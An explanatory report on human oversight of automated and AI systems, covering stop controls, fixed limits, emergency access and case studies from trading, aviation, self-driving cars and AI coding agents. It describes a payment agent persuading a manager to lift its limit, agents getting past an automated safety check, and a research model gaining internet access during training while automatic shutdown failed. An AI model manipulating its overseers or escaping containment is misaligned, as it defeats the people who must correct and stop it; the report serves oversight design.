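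- It can attempt a refusal from the software's account, and then every equivalent it can think of, such as an award of €0.
- It can try to change the limit from the same account, including any settings file or running total on which the limit depends.
- It can switch off the checker. If refusals then go through, the limit disappears whenever the checker fails.
- It can give the checker missing or false data and see whether the claim goes to a caseworker.

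A test can reveal a fault, but passing it proves little. Anderson argued that when a team the military employed to break into its own computers failed to do so, the only safe conclusion was that nobody knew whether the computer was secure. Proving a small checker's code correct gives stronger assurance, but the proof covers only the code and leaves the assumptions about people and hardware untested.

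The assumption about people may be the weakest. A payment agent that cannot raise its own limit can still write to the manager who can, with a plausible reason and a link to click. If the manager approves fifty such requests a day, each within seconds, the agent in effect sets its own limit. The trading rules guard against this by requiring both authorisation and a check by the risk management function. An agency could do the same, and could also prevent the system from contacting the people who control its limits.

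## How operators intervene, and when they cannot

A database that rejects refusals from the rent-support software's account works even when nobody is there. Paragraph 103 and Recital 73 also call for a system that is "responsive to the human operator", which is useful only if somebody gives an order in time and the order has the intended effect. Neither text defines the phrase, but Article 14(4)(d) and (e) of the AI Act come closest to a definition by listing what overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do.

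### The powers in Article 14(4)

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system halt in a safe state.

Each power depends on five conditions: a visible signal that something is wrong, the authority to act, enough time, a control that works, and a safe result. Article 26 requires the agency to give the operator that authority. The table applies the other four conditions to the rent-support system.

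| Power | Signal | Time available | Control | Safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | The claim is of a kind the system handles badly | Until the system runs | A way to decide claims by hand | Claims do not pile up |
| Disregarding an output | Payslips that contradict the score | Until the caseworker decides | A screen that accepts a different decision | Her decision is at least as good |
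| Reversing an output | A complaint or an audit | Until the harm is permanent | A way to reopen the claim | Back payment and a corrected record |
| Intervening | Refusals double overnight | Until the letters go out | A setting that holds refusals while grants continue | The other functions still work |
| Stopping | An alarm, or a fault nobody can locate | Until the letters go out | A stop button that works when the software does not | Caseworkers take over the waiting claims |

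A caseworker can disregard an output with almost no help from the provider, by deciding differently. Reversing an output depends mainly on the agency, since a software company cannot recall a letter or pay three months' arrears. Stopping the system depends most on the provider. The word "or" in point (e) might allow a provider to offer a stop button without any more selective way to intervene, but a manager who can pause refusals alone will probably act sooner than one who must also halt every grant.

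The signal should not come only from the system the operator is watching. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a target for attackers, who might tamper with the information overseers receive, block their commands or threaten them. A broken system can also mislead its overseers without any attacker. If the rent-support software counts its own refusals, a fault that doubles them might also corrupt the count, so the agency should also count the refusal letters in its post room.

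### Too fast to find the cause

Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop the faulty trading software that cost the firm over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute. By then, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

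When the SEC announced the case, it noted that Knight's computers had sent staff emails identifying an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's risk-monitoring tool also had no link to its order system, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its capital limits. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the orders continued while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

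The staff first tried to diagnose the fault while the system was live, but forty-five minutes was too little time for that, though it would have been enough to press a stop button. The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading now requires investment firms to have a control that can be used without a diagnosis. This "kill functionality" must be able to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm's monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

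The kill function cannot undo trades that have already gone through. If Knight had stopped after two minutes and its losses had grown at a steady rate, it would still have lost about $20 million and been left with shares it had to sell. When an event is over in seconds, nobody has time to press a stop button, so only limits set in advance can help.

### Control that comes back too late

A system can also use up the available time before it requests help. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, a car that reaches the limits of what it can handle issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts slowing to a stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in that time.

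Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover also requires enough awareness of the situation, and a driver who has just taken the wheel after watching a film may not know that a lorry is alongside. The regulation therefore requires the car to keep driving during those ten seconds and to stop if nobody responds.

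Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no comparable fallback in March 2018, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly misclassified her. The software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety operator could brake at any time during the drive, but the alert came too late for anyone to react to it.

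### A control the operator does not understand

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, triggered MCAS, conventional flight software designed to prevent stalls by pushing the nose down. Each time the pilots raised the nose, MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times over several minutes. Two switches between their seats would have cut off the motor that MCAS was using. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew never used the switches before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

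The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped that crew recognise a problem with the motor, and they used the switches and reached their destination. The signals and controls were the same on both flights, so the outcomes almost certainly differed because the crews understood the situation differently. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

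Knowing about MCAS was not enough for the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 to regain control in March 2019. They had been able to learn about the system after the first crash, and they used the switches to turn off the motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose up, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the wheel. They apparently turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

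A duty manager needs to know what keeps running after she presses stop. If a separate program prints letters from a queue, 200 wrong refusals could still go out in the post after she halts the rent-support software. A practice halt on a quiet afternoon would reveal this.

### When stopping does harm

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. The taxi was programmed to reach a safe state by pulling over, which would have been sensible after a minor collision with another car. No single manoeuvre is safe in every situation, so a provider has to define the safe state for different circumstances and test how the system reaches it.

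Restarting a system also carries risks. In one incident at OpenAI, a protective circuit breaker paused part of the system that assigns computers to AI models. Other programs continued to queue changes based on old information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took computers out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. If the benefits agency halts its software on Monday and restarts it on Thursday, it should discard the queued proposals and recalculate them from current records.

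### Who may lift a limit

Stopping a system makes it do less, but operators sometimes want it to do more than a constraint allows. Human authority then conflicts with the fixed limit.

Airbus airliners show why a designer might limit the operator too. In normal flight, their computers do not let a pilot pull the nose up far enough to stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can therefore pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest safe climb without judging the limit. Outside aviation, a limit may also protect other people from the operator. A manager with a savings target has a reason to let the software refuse claims by itself, and a fraudster, or the system itself, may persuade a worker to lift a limit.

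Qantas Flight 72 supports the case for letting operators override fixed limits. In October 2008 a faulty unit on an Airbus A330 sent false readings, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down to correct a danger that did not exist. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. The designers had written the limit to handle a stall and had not foreseen this combination of false readings, but the captain could see that the aircraft was flying normally. Fixed limits also take authority away from operators whom the law may still hold responsible for the result.

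Both arguments are sound, so the choice depends on the limit. One test is whether any emergency could make the forbidden action urgent. After a flood, the agency may need to pay 400 families more than its €700 cap, and a duty manager should be able to lift the cap that night. No emergency requires software to refuse claims without a caseworker, so duty managers don't need the power to allow it. The people who set the agency's policy can change that rule slowly.

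One common design for limits that may need lifting urgently is emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, which lets one authorised person lift the limit at once. The system records who did it, when and why, and somebody else examines the record soon afterwards. This suits harms that people can reverse, because the check comes too late to prevent them. The access must also keep working during the emergency. BestHub's summary of an OpenAI outage lists among the remedies emergency access that lets engineers reach the control system even when it is overloaded. If managers use emergency access 50 times a week, it has become routine and the agency should change the limit.

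Two-person release protects better against a dishonest or deceived individual because nobody can lift the limit alone, but the second person may be asleep. Suppose each manager answers nine out of ten night calls. If the agency needs both of two named managers, it can lift the limit only 81% of the time, but if it needs any two of four, it can do so 99.6% of the time. In either design, the limit should return automatically, perhaps after an hour. Stopping the rent-support software should still take only one person, because a needless halt usually does less harm than a day's wrong refusals.

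### How people supervise AI agents

People who use AI coding agents can face hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users turned off approval requests. According to an Anthropic study of February 2026, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, Blockchain News reports from the same study, the share exceeded 40%, while users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Experienced users were apparently moving from approving actions beforehand to correcting the agent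 as it worked. The figures do not show that they supervised better, since users may interrupt because they have changed their minds, and nobody counted the harmful actions they failed to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some users may simply have changed a default setting that did not suit them.

By August, users were approving 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, probably in some cases because of taste and not danger. The difference suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

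An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding approval requests to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked by only about half a percentage point, to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. However, the testers were working on a project that was not their own, and a developer might take more care with a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. For this experiment, it reports catch rates for the testers and the check (*c*, in the terms used for reviewers)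 but not how often either wrongly blocked safe commands (*f*).

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are a poor measure of how common such harm is overall. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

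The automated check became the default for individual and team plans in August. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but users can leave the automated mode or run the command themselves. This gives them emergency access without involving a second person. The check also missed 11% of the planted commands, so the agent can sometimes get past it.

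OpenAI describes another arrangement for long-running agents. A monitor follows the whole session, and if it detects a possible breach of a limit, it can pause the agent until the user decides whether to continue. This leaves the user with fewer requests to judge. How well it works depends on the number of false alarms, because someone who has dismissed 30 of them may dismiss the next alert without reading it.

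### What a 35-second halt covers

OpenAI has also built a stop control for its research computers, one of the safeguards it described on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. The halt works even if researchers have not written a stop function into their own programs, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay occurs because the computers store a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again.

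The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, and most of the delay can come before that order. In September 2026 a research model gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A faster halt would have prevented most of that delay only if someone had ordered it soon after the alert.

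OpenAI had set targets for the earlier steps in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This burden of proof is sensible because staff don't have to find the cause before they pause the activity, which is what Knight's technicians tried to do. But if both steps take the full half hour, the 35 seconds make up about 1% of the total.

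A large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 more actions before the halt. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to the products customers use. Halting a model's output also does not reverse what it has already done.

### Responsibility without a practical chance to act

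When a system fails, people tend to blame the operator who had the power to stop it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, suddenly giving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

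The Tempe crash partly fits the argument. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had chosen the one-second delay and reduced the crew from two people to one.

The reply to Elish is that some operators have a practical chance to intervene and waste it. The investigators concluded that the Tempe operator could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. Excusing every operator who works with automation would give operators less reason to pay attention, and would be unfair to the people an attentive operator could have saved. This reply is sound about the operator's conduct, but it does not excuse Uber. People find it hard to watch a machine that rarely fails, and the investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little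 about that. The operator and the company can each be responsible for what they could have done differently.

An agency can use the same reasoning to assign responsibility. If the duty manager saw the alarm, had a working stop button and ignored the alarm for an hour, she should answer for that hour. If the alarm went to a screen that nobody was assigned to watch, the person who planned the rota should answer instead. A manager who knows the button is broken but signs the weekly form saying it works is responsible for the false report, even if she could not have stopped the system later.

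Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar division. Someone in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car issues a transition demand, which tells the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. Its fairness therefore depends on whether that time is long enough to take over. The EU's AI Act places no duties on the individual employee who oversees the system, but national criminal and employment law can still apply to that employee. An agency should therefore record when each alarm appeared, who received it and how long the stop control took to work. Without those records, an inquiry may know only who was on duty.
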